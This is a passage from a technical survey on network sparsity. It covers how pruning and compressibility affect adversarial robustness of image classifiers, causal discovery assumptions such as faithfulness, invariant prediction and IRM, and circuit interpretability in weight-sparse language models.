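Adversarial training made networks more robust at every level of compressibility, but the more compressible ones were still less robust than the others, by about the same proportion as before. The weakness also carried over to new tasks. When the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-100, froze everything but its last layer and retrained that layer for CIFAR-10, greater compressibility in the original training still meant less robustness.

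The researchers pruned filters from two adversarially trained networks, one ordinary and one compressible. The ordinary network was more robust before pruning, but it quickly lost both accuracy and robustness as filters were removed, while the compressible one kept much more of both. The compressible network is therefore the better choice when many filters must be removed, though it never matched the unpruned ordinary network.

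In another experiment, shrinking weights and concentrating them had opposite effects on robustness. *Group lasso*, a standard penalty for structured sparsity, both shrinks weights and concentrates them in fewer neurons. Without a correction for shrinking, a very weak group lasso penalty made a network slightly more robust. As the penalty grew, the effect of concentration outweighed that of shrinking, and robustness fell.

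Sparsity among individual weights can offset some of the harm. Barsbey and colleagues found that adding an L1 penalty compensated for neuron compressibility under attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but did not help with spectral compressibility under attacks that limit Euclidean distance. The last two rows of the matrix table have the same pattern. Replacing a row of four ones with a single 2 halves the largest row sum, from 4 to 2, but leaves the Euclidean magnification at 2.

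### Removing weights from image networks

The idea that sparsity should bring robustness is older than either theorem. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, cited Occam's razor as their reason to expect this. They proved that when weights are set to zero at random, an upper limit on the network's average sensitivity near a given input falls as the probability of zeroing each weight rises. Like the 2025 pruning theorem, this result holds the surviving weights fixed and concerns an upper limit.

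In their experiments, they repeatedly removed a third of the remaining weights and retrained the network. Nonlinear networks became more robust up to a point and then less so, and the decline could begin before ordinary accuracy fell. They also tested two publicly available networks that had been very heavily pruned. The first had lost 99% of its weights. Its accuracy under a simple one-step attack was 68%, compared with 79% for the original, and the average change needed to fool it was 36% smaller. The second had lost 98%. Its accuracy under the one-step attack was higher than the original's (38% against 27%), but a smaller change was enough to fool it. Testing with a single attack can therefore be misleading about how pruning affects robustness.

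In linear classifiers, by contrast, sparsity helped when the attacker could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, but not when the limit was on Euclidean distance. This is because an attacker who can move every input by up to ε can shift the output by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and for a given Euclidean length of the weight vector w, this sum tends to be smaller when fewer weights are nonzero. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of ε can shift the output by up to ε times the length of w, regardless of how many weights are nonzero.

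*Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) reports the most favorable recent results. Its method starts from a network trained on several *domains*, such as photographs and cartoons of the same kinds of object. For each weight, it checks whether the different domains call for a change in the same direction. With three domains, a weight scores −1 if all three directions match and +1/3 if one differs. The method combines this score with a learned estimate of how useful the weight is, and tends to remove weights with high scores. The remaining weights stay frozen, as the pruning theorem requires.

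Sazdar and colleagues removed 80% of the weights from a 50-layer network and attacked it on two datasets, PACS and OfficeHome. The pruned network was more accurate than the original in 37 of 40 comparisons under attack. The table gives its accuracy on domains that were not in the training data when it was attacked with projected gradient descent.

| Largest change per pixel | PACS, original | PACS, pruned | OfficeHome, original | OfficeHome, pruned |
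|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 85.2% | 67.3% | 62.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 61.7% | 75.9% | 39.3% | 47.6% |
| 2/255 | 24.4% | 46.2% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| 8/255 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 2.3% |

The improvement is large for small changes, but both networks fail at 8/255, a size commonly used to test adversarially trained networks. The attacks took at most ten steps, so attacks with more steps might narrow the gap. The researchers did not attack networks pruned by other methods, so it is unclear whether the robustness comes from removing weights in general or from removing those on which the domains disagree.

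The choice of which weights to remove matters for ordinary accuracy. Removing the smallest 80% without retraining reduced accuracy on new domains in PACS to 47%, compared with 86% for the researchers' own method. Across five datasets, removing 40% of the weights with their method slightly raised average accuracy on new domains, from 65.7% to 65.9%, but removing 80% lowered it to 62.2%. The heavily pruned network was therefore more robust to small attacks but, on average, less robust to a change of domain.

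Pruning can also aim directly at robustness. In *adversarial pruning*, each weight gets an importance score, and training adjusts the scores so that the highest-scoring weights do well under attack. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) made this selection more stable by adjusting the scores so that small changes in them do little harm. On CIFAR-10, under a strong combination of attacks with changes of up to 8/255, an 18-layer network was 50.1% accurate with 80% of its weights removed, 49.5% with 95% removed and 43.0% with 99% removed. Very sparse networks can therefore keep a good deal of robustness if pruning and later fine-tuning both take attacks into account.

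Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) found in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* that pruning neither helped nor hurt robustness much. They adversarially trained a small network on MNIST, removed the smallest weights and retrained it. Accuracy under attack was 91.2% without pruning, 92.3% with 60% of the weights removed and 89.6% with 80% removed. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs.

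They also simulated faulty hardware by setting weights to zero at random without retraining, which is the operation in the pruning theorem. With 80% of the unpruned network's weights zeroed, ordinary accuracy fell from 98.4% to 11.8% and accuracy under attack fell from 91.2% to 11.3%. The attack then lowered accuracy by half a point instead of seven, but only because the network was already barely better than guessing.

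### Easier proofs

A sparser network can also be easier to verify, even if it is no more robust. This argument for sparsity does not depend on Occam's razor. Testing a network with attacks can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. *Formal verification* tries to prove that no allowed change to a given input alters the network's answer.

Much of the difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Each one either passes its sum on or outputs zero, and once we know which units do each, the network is linear and easy to check. But if 30 units could go either way over the allowed inputs, there may be about a billion combinations to check. Removing ten of those units reduces the number to about a million. Practical verifiers avoid checking every combination, but the general problem remains hard. As Barsbey and colleagues note, computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for very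 simple networks.

Removing individual weights can also help. Suppose a unit has one input with a weight of 1 and fifty inputs with weights of 0.02. The first input is 0.15, the others are 0, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. The unit's sum can then be anything from −0.05 to 0.35, so the verifier has to handle both the negative and positive cases. Without the fifty small weights, the sum stays between 0.05 and 0.25, so it is always positive and the verifier can treat the unit as linear.

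Pruning is not guaranteed to make a network easier to verify, because removing a weight can move a unit's sum closer to zero and create a new case to check. Unstructured pruning may also leave nearly every unit in place, so a large network with 80% of its weights removed can still be too hard to verify exactly. Structured pruning removes units directly, but training a network to prepare it for this pruning can create the sensitive directions that attackers exploit.

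The 2 × 2 example shows that pruning can make a network both easier to certify and less robust. Before pruning, the bound of 2 was 41% above the true magnification. Pruning lowered the bound to 1.73 and raised the true magnification, so the bound was then only 7% too high.

The case for easier verification currently rests more on this kind of reasoning than on the pruning experiments. Pedley, Barsbey, Guo and Sazdar, each with colleagues, attacked their networks or calculated bounds and estimates, but none reported how long a formal verifier took before and after pruning. An engineer can make that comparison for a particular network without assuming that the true rule is simple. A successful proof would cover only the inputs and changes the engineer specified, so it would not rule out a shortcut that fails on other data.

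## Sparse causal graphs and the causes of the data

As the study of LEGO prices showed, a model can be easy to read and still mislead people about what causes what in the world. An engineer can find which parts of a network produce its output by changing a part and seeing whether the output changes, but this does not reveal the causes of the data. For example, a model with a single weight that forecasts storms from a barometer reading is completely readable, because that reading alone determines the forecast. But it does not reveal what causes storms, and moving the barometer's needle by hand would not cause one.

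Researchers in *causal discovery* try to infer causes from data, often without experiments. They rely on the simplicity of a graph of the variables, not the simplicity of a network that predicts one of them.

### Causal razors

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and no loops. The *Markov condition* is that each variable is independent of everything not downstream of it once the values of its direct causes are known. Suppose a fall in air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm. Low readings and storms are then correlated, but among days with the same pressure, the reading gives no information about whether there will be a storm.

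The Markov condition rules out graphs with too few arrows but not graphs with too many. A graph that connects every pair of variables implies no independence, so it fits any data. Causal discovery therefore needs a further assumption. *Causal Razors* (Lam, 2023) compares eleven "causal razors", including the Markov condition. The table gives five of them, and each implies those above it.

| Assumption | What it requires of the true graph | Can data contradict it? |
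|---|---|---|
| Markov condition | Every independence it implies holds in the data | No |
| SGS-minimality | Removing any arrow would break the Markov condition | No |
| Pearl-minimality | No other Markov graph implies all the same independences and more | No |
| Frugality | No other Markov graph has fewer arrows | No |
| Faithfulness | It implies every independence in the data | Sometimes |

Two dice and their total show how the minimality conditions differ. The true graph has an arrow from each die to the total and implies that the dice are independent. Another graph has arrows from the total to both dice and from one die to the other. Removing any one of its three arrows would make it imply an independence that does not hold, so it is SGS-minimal. It is not Pearl-minimal, because it does not imply that the dice are independent, as the true graph does.

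The last column covers data collected without experiments. Every dataset has at least one graph with the fewest arrows, so such data can't show that frugality is false. A failure of faithfulness is detectable if the pattern of independences matches no graph, but not if a wrong graph matches the data perfectly. Such data can't confirm any of the five assumptions. Even if faithfulness holds, the direction of some arrows may remain unknown. For example, X→Y and Y→X both imply no independences.

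Each razor has its own justification. The Markov condition comes from Hans Reichenbach's principle that correlated variables have a causal connection, but it can fail if the data omit a common cause. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls such omissions inevitable in practice. SGS-minimality is fairly safe if an arrow means that some intervention on one variable would change the other, since an unnecessary arrow would then be false. Lam also reports arguments for Pearl-minimality, mainly for sparse graphs with few triangles.

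Frugality has intuitive appeal, and in linear models with normally distributed noise it also reduces the number of parameters, because each arrow has one coefficient. With categorical variables, however, a graph with fewer arrows can have more parameters. For five yes-or-no variables, four arrows that all point to the same variable require 20 probabilities, while five arrows spread more evenly can require only 11. Lam shows that counting arrows and counting parameters can rank two graphs differently even when both fit the same data. Fewer parameters are easier to estimate, but that is no evidence that the world has few arrows. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) considers a causal model that may be "merely the simplest model" consistent with the observations and experiments so far, and holds that removing further arrows makes it less plausible.

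### A cancellation that reverses an arrow

The main argument for faithfulness is that an independence the true graph does not imply would be a coincidence. The following example shows what such a coincidence can do. Let X have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Y = 2X + noise,

Z = Y − 2X + noise,

where both noise terms are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The true graph has three arrows: X→Y, X→Z and Y→Z. X raises Z by 2 through Y and lowers it by 2 directly. Substituting the first equation into the second leaves only the two noise terms in Z, so X and Z are independent.

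A graph can omit the arrow between X and Z only if it implies that X and Z are independent and implies no false independence. The chain X→Y→Z fails because it implies that X and Z are independent once Y is known, which is false. X→Y←Z succeeds, and it is the only graph with two arrows or fewer that fits. With Y = 2X + 0.5Z + noise and a noise variance of 0.5, it reproduces the distribution of the data exactly, so collecting more data would not rule it out. Some methods find the direction of arrows from noise that is not normal, but they would not work here because the noise is normal.

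The two graphs make different predictions about experiments:

| Experiment | True average result | Prediction of X→Y←Z |
|---|---|---|
| Set X to 10 | Y = 20, Z = 0 | Y = 20, Z = 0 |
| Set Y to 10 | Z = 10 | Z = 0 |
| Set Z to 10 | Y = 0 | Y = 5 |

The sparsest graph reverses the arrow between Y and Z, so someone who used it to control Z would not change Y, even though changing Y would affect Z. An experiment that changed only X would not reveal the mistake.

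The true graph satisfies the Markov condition and SGS-minimality but violates the three stronger assumptions. The wrong graph satisfies all five, so checking the assumptions against the data does not reveal the error.

### How often effects nearly cancel

Defenders of faithfulness reply that exact cancellation almost never happens. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) gives the covariance of X and Z in such a graph as the direct effect plus the product of the effects along the path through Y. Here that is −2 + 2 × 1 = 0. If the three effects are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of an exact zero is zero.

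But a finite sample can't distinguish zero from nearly zero. If the direct effect were −1.9 instead of −2, the correlation between X and Z would be about 0.07. With 100 observations, a standard test at the 5% level would detect it about 11% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,600 observations.

Uhler and colleagues measured how common such near misses are. They generated 10,000 random graphs for each setting and drew the effects uniformly from −1 to 1. A graph failed if any two variables that should be dependent had a correlation below a threshold in absolute value, either directly or after controlling for other variables. With ten variables, each connected to two others on average, nearly all the graphs failed at a threshold of 0.1, about 90% at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 reliably takes about 78,000 observations.

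A graph failed if even one correlation was small, and ten variables give up to 11,520 correlations to check, so these figures do not mean that causal discovery gets 90% of arrows wrong. Some of the small correlations come from weak arrows rather than cancellation, and missing a weak cause may do little harm. When Uhler and colleagues excluded weak effects, far fewer tree-shaped graphs failed, because a tree has only one path between any two variables. In graphs with many paths, excluding weak effects made hardly any difference, since strong effects can cancel too. The results also depend on the uniform distribution of effects, and a distribution with more strong effects would produce fewer failures.

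Real causes sometimes work against each other. In Lam's example, contraceptive pills slightly raise the risk of stroke directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which raises the risk too. If the two effects are close in size, a study may find no relation between pills and strokes. Cancellation is even more likely in systems that regulate themselves. A thermostat turns up the heating as the weather gets colder, so indoor temperature may hardly vary with outdoor temperature even in a badly insulated house.

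The reply about exact cancellation is therefore correct but gives little protection in practice, at least for graphs with many paths and ordinary sample sizes.

### Causes and proxies

A sparse predictor can also mislead without cancellation, by using a proxy in place of a cause. Suppose the severity of a storm is the sum of a fall in air pressure, the humidity and some noise, all independent with variance 1. An old barometer's reading is the sum of the pressure fall and the humidity, plus an error with variance 0.2.

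The best single input is the barometer, which accounts for 61% of the variation in severity. Either cause alone accounts for 33%, and both together account for 67%. An engineer who accepts a loss of six percentage points for a sparser model therefore replaces both causes with one of their effects.

Now suppose the barometer breaks and its needle moves at random over the same range. The barometer model's mean squared error rises from 1.2 to 4.8, which is worse than the 3.0 from always predicting the average. The model that uses the two causes still has an error of 1.0. The theorem on sparse features gives no guarantee for the barometer model, because the shift affects an input that model uses.

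Even with unlimited data, a sparse method can select effects as well as causes. The smallest set of inputs that predicts as well as all of them is usually the *Markov blanket*, which contains the predicted variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. For a disease, those effects include symptoms. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes selecting clinical predictors from the Markov blanket, which makes models shorter and less likely to include variables that differ between settings. It also describes a stricter proposal to use only causes of the outcome. The stricter rule can help if hospitals record symptoms differently, but it excludes information that may be very useful for diagnosis.

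*Causal Regularization* (2019) recommends stronger regularization for causal models than prediction requires, but adds that this would not solve any of the hard problems of causal inference. The advice can backfire in the barometer example, where a stronger L1 penalty moves weight from the two causes to the barometer because one weight can replace two.

### Predictions that survive interventions

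Predicting from direct causes does have an advantage for robustness. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proves for linear models that the relation between a variable and its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any other variables. The proof assumes that nobody intervenes on the predicted variable itself and that it shares no hidden common cause with its direct causes. The result would not apply to a storm forecast if a change in climate altered how pressure produces storms.

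The model also needs the complete set of direct causes. In the cancellation example, the direct causes of Z are X and Y. If the variance of X rises from 1 to 4, the rule Z = Y − 2X works as well as before, but the best rule that uses Y alone changes from Z = 0.2Y to about Z = 0.06Y.

Peters and colleagues based a method called *invariant causal prediction* on this property. It takes data from several environments, such as different hospitals or experiments, and tests whether each set of inputs has the same relation to the target in every environment. It returns only the inputs that are in every set that passes. The table applies this idea to predicting Z. Each cell gives the best rule and the variance of its error.

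| Inputs | Original environment | X has variance 4 | Noise in Y has variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Z = 0; 2.0 | Z = 0; 2.0 | Z = 0; 4.0 |
| X | Z = 0; 2.0 | Z = 0; 2.0 | Z = 0; 4.0 |
| Y | Z = 0.20Y; 1.8 | Z = 0.06Y; 1.9 | Z = 0.43Y; 2.7 |
| X and Y | Z = Y − 2X; 1.0 | Z = Y − 2X; 1.0 | Z = Y − 2X; 1.0 |

With data from the first and third environments, only the set containing both X and Y passes, so the method finds the true causes of Z, whereas Z has no causes in the sparsest graph for the original data. The method does not require faithfulness or knowledge of which variable changed.

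With data from the first two environments, the sets that pass are X and Y together, X alone, and the empty set. No input belongs to all three, so the method reports no causes. This result contains no false claim, but it is little help to an engineer. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) notes that in practice the method often reports few or no causes, for instance when the environments are too similar.

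A stable predictor may also be less accurate than one that uses more of the available variables. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer from its causes and symptoms in two groups of patients with different skin tones. A model that uses only the causes is safe, but it leaves out the symptoms. If a symptom's relation to the disease is the same in both groups, including it improves accuracy without losing stability. No amount of data from the first group alone can show whether the relation is the same in the second.

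The argument for invariant predictors is therefore strongest when future conditions vary widely. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) analyzes a linear example in which the effects of the unstable inputs vary randomly around zero from task to task. It proves that the invariant predictor has a lower squared error, averaged over new tasks, than a predictor trained on all the pooled data.

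### When only a few mechanisms change

Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues propose a more general link between causes and robustness in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021). Their *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis holds that a small change in a distribution usually affects only a few of the causal mechanisms that produce the data. A mechanism is the rule by which a variable depends on its direct causes. For example, replacing a hospital's scanner changes how a disease appears in images but not how the disease develops.

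In the cancellation example, the true graph splits the distribution into P(X), P(Y | X) and P(Z | X, Y). If the variance of the noise in Y rises from 1 to 3, only P(Y | X) changes. The wrong graph splits the distribution into P(X), P(Z) and P(Y | X, Z). P(Z) changes because the variance of Z rises from 2 to 4, and P(Y | X, Z) changes because the weight on Z in the equation for Y rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Counting changes therefore favors the true graph, even though it has more arrows.

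Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) base a scoring method on this hypothesis in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*. They prove that the method identifies the whole causal graph with high probability if the hypothesis holds. The hypothesis would also make adaptation easier because, according to *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024), a causal model needs adjustment only in the parts that changed, while a model with another structure needs retuning as a whole.

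This kind of sparsity bears more directly on robustness than the number of arrows does, because it concerns what differs between training and use. It is still an assumption about the world, though. When a model is used at a different hospital, the scanners, patients and treatment rules may all change at once.

### Learning invariant features from images

These methods need data in which someone has already measured the relevant variables. A photograph consists of pixels, and no single pixel causes an animal to be a cat. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which tries to learn suitable features from several training environments. It looks for features Φ on which the same final classifier β is the best one in every environment. The practical version minimizes the average over environments of

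Rₑ(Φ, β) + λ‖∇Rₑ(Φ, β)‖²,

where Rₑ is the error in environment e and ∇ is its gradient with respect to β. A large gradient means that a different classifier would do better in that environment, so the penalty discourages features whose relation to the label varies.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a model with two kinds of hidden features: invariant features, which have the same relation to the label in every environment, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. A function f combines both kinds into the network's input. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each training environment, so its negative results are not due to small samples.

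If f is linear, IRM's best solution uses only the invariant features if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Suppose there are two environmental features, equally noisy everywhere. Their average values for the positive class are 3 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 3 in the other, with the signs reversed for the negative class. Their sum averages 4 for the positive class in both environments, so it passes IRM's test, and using it lowers the training error. But in a new environment where the positive-class averages are −3 and −1, the sum points to the wrong class. If a third training environment had averages of 2 and 1, the sum would average 3 there and fail the test. A problem with 100 environmental features would need 101 training environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more general point that a spurious feature can look invariant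 if the right factors do not vary across the environments.

If f is nonlinear, more environments may still not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that uses only the invariant features near the training data, but everywhere else uses the same features as ordinary training, including the environmental ones. With 1,000 environmental features and a suitable choice of what counts as near, fewer than three training inputs in 100 trillion fall outside the region near the training data. IRM's penalty is therefore almost zero, and no realistic dataset would reveal the difference. But in a new environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every input falls outside the region, and the network makes the same predictions as ordinary training. If the environmental features have reversed their relation to the label strongly enough, nearly all of those predictions are wrong.

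The theorem proves that such a network exists and that IRM's objective hardly penalizes it, but it does not prove that training will find it. A bias toward simple functions might steer training away from a rule that changes so abruptly, but IRM does not guarantee this. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered all the possibilities, one could expect ordinary training to do just as well.

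Other evidence against IRM does not depend on such an unusual network. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that its practical version can miss natural invariances in very simple problems and then do worse than ordinary training in new environments. They also find it extremely sensitive to the particular sample. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a comparison on images in four styles, in which IRM averaged 58.0% accuracy and ordinary training averaged 60.6%. IRM did worse on each of the four styles. The comparison does not test IRM on a shortcut that reverses, the case that best suits it, but an engineer can't count on meeting that case.

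Work in 2026 has not removed these difficulties. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) adapts invariance to language models and notes that earlier methods mostly dealt with classifying images or tabular data. Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training often beats invariant methods on realistic tests: the available environments usually do not determine which features are invariant, and even the right invariant features may predict poorly in the setting of interest.

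Kostin and colleagues propose a method that uses a small number of labeled examples from the new setting. An engineer first lists the sets of inputs that might be invariant and trains a linear model on each, using the plentiful old data. The new examples then help choose among these models. The procedure discards models that do clearly worse than one trained on the new examples alone, which protects against false causal assumptions. It then repeatedly combines the remaining models and drops those that differ too much from the combination.

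This helps only if the best candidate's error is lower than the others' by at least about (log M)/n, ignoring constants, where n is the number of new examples and M is the number of candidates. For 100 examples and eight candidates, that is about 0.02. If the gap is smaller, provably no method can reliably pick the better model, but a wrong choice then adds little error. In favorable cases, the number of new examples needed for an excess error of ε falls from about d/ε to about d, where d is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs and an excess error of 0.01, that is a drop from about 10,000 examples to about 100. Large changes in the causal mechanisms tend to produce large gaps, so partial knowledge of causes is most useful when the new setting differs greatly from the old one.

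## Weight-sparse language models and the causes inside a network

Researchers often can't determine causes in the world from observational data, but they can experiment freely on a network. They can therefore test the second step of the argument for simpler networks, that people can understand them more easily. In the most direct test so far, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models with almost all their weights at zero and then looked for the parts that do particular tasks.

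Ordinary language models are hard to interpret because each neuron connects to thousands of others and responds to many unrelated things. One hypothesis, called *superposition*, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Limiting each neuron to a few connections gives the network less opportunity to spread concepts this way.

### Training and pruning

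The models are transformers that predict the next token in Python code. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is called a *channel*. Neurons read from a token's channels and write back to them, while attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the neurons and channels to be active at once, so the results don't come from weight sparsity alone.

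They then wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest *circuit* that could still do each one. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons and channels, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The search learns an on/off switch for every node, minimizing the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. It fixes each switched-off node at its average value over the training data, which is called *mean ablation*, and leaves the weights unchanged. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

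### A circuit that closes quotation marks

A Python string has to end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark and write to two channels. One channel is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

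2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first channel to score all the earlier tokens, so it attends mostly to the opening mark.

3. The head copies the second channel's value from the opening mark to the last token. A positive value makes the model choose a double mark, and a negative value makes it choose a single one.

Attention gives each token a share proportional to e raised to its score. If the opening mark scores 6 and 20 other tokens score 0, the mark gets about 95% of the attention, so the text inside the string has little effect.

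The circuit's main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think a person could probably have found this circuit by following the edges, without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied in detail.

### Necessary and sufficient parts

A circuit is *sufficient* if the model can still do the task when researchers ablate everything else, and *necessary* if the model fails when they ablate only the circuit. Gao and colleagues' circuits passed both tests. The search selects circuits for sufficiency, so the necessity test is the more independent evidence.

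The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. This figure counts edges, which favors sparse models. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one may have only a few. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the comparison on short stories but counted nodes instead. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, but on the third only some of them did.

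Ablation tests support causal claims about the network because they are experiments on it. The researcher sets a node's value directly and keeps the input and the weights the same, so no hidden common cause can explain the change in output. But the tests don't support causal claims about the outside world. If a network relied on the backgrounds in Waterbirds, ablation could show that its water detector causes the answer "waterbird", but not that standing near water makes a bird a waterbird. A person would need to know something about birds to see that the network is using a shortcut.

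### Sparse but not small

Sparse networks often have few weights in total, so their readability might come from being small. Gao and colleagues separated the effects of sparsity and size by varying the number of nonzero weights, from 0.9 million to 14.8 million, and the total number of weights, up to about a billion. With the total fixed, setting more weights to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model with the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions. This spread the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron had fewer.

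The wider model also belongs to a larger model class. Specifying which million weights are nonzero takes about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million to choose from, and 11.4 million bits if there are a billion. Blumer and colleagues' bound for finite classes would therefore favor the narrower model, although the wider one is easier to interpret and predicts better.

Another kind of sparsity gives a similar result. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) left the weights dense but let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block be active at a time. To measure readability, they had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the text that activated it most. The model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples, a test on which guessing would score 0.5.

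| Model | Readability score |
|---|---|
| Dense, 256 neurons per layer | 0.565 |
| Dense, 1,024 neurons per layer (same loss as the sparse model) | 0.605 |
| Dense, 8,192 neurons per layer | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8,192 neurons per layer | 0.866 |

The smallest network had the lowest score, though the differences among the dense networks are within or close to the margin of error. The two widest networks have the same number of neurons, so the much larger gap between them must come from sparsity.

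### The cost of sparse training

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar capability, even though engineers often expect sparsity to save computation. Graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second when multiplying dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion of other kinds. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

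Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists both the cost and this limit as unsolved. Each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues interpreted took about a day of a researcher's time, even though they had chosen those circuits for their apparent simplicity.

Starting from an existing model may take fewer resources. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones, so that each unit between the two matrices reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Their circuits generally needed fewer edges than those from other methods to preserve the model's behavior equally well, and fitting the matrices took less than 1% as much data. They tested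 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix in the largest.

Some circuits in dense models are already fairly small. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons in an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters could almost fully reproduce its choice between singular and plural verbs. This weakens the case for sparse training, which takes a lot of compute, if the aim is only to find the neurons that matter. But each of those neurons still has dense connections, so working out how they produce the answer may be much harder.

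### Whether a circuit is what the model uses

Drori's replication also raised the most serious doubt about these circuits, which is that pruning can create a mechanism the full model doesn't use. In one test, Drori looked for a circuit that would predict "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a rule with no basis in the training data. Pruning found one that was more than 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of predicting "he" or "she".

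Cancellation may explain this, as a commenter on Drori's post suggests. Suppose one node raises the score of "is" by 5 after a man's name, another lowers it by 5, and both average about zero over all text. Their effects cancel in the full model, but a circuit that keeps the first node and ablates the second favors "is" after a man's name.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the model should continue with "him" to match the first name. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have used the first rule. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs, which differed only in their random starting points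 and the order of the data, produced circuits that were almost always wrong on those prompts. Pruning had found a shortcut because both rules fitted its examples equally well, which is also why training finds shortcuts.

These results are evidence against the pruning method, not against weight-sparse training. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, and says that averages might have given more faithful circuits but would take about 100 nodes for the "he" or "she" task. Gao and colleagues used averages, but acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass stricter tests, such as replacing supposedly irrelevant nodes with values taken at random from real text.

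Showing that a model needs a component can also mislead us about what the component does. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied 12 neurons in a small dense model choosing which of two cities is a country's capital. Setting the neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons, but they showed no sign of carrying information about the particular cities. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined circuits made of whole components and found that ablating the circuit for one task harmed unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself, because the circuits largely shared the same components.

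Studying weights one at a time avoids the need for pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a weight to zero, found the text where this changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models had a rule that passed. The share was 9.6% in one of Drori's sparse models and 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. This is good evidence that weight sparsity itself makes a network more readable, though most of the weights in the sparse models still had no short description that passed.

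### More than one circuit

A circuit that passes the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity may not be the only one that does. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2, an early dense language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. They searched for one circuit, then for another with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each passed the sufficiency test, with 100% accuracy on its own. Each also passed the necessity test, because removing either one from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names.

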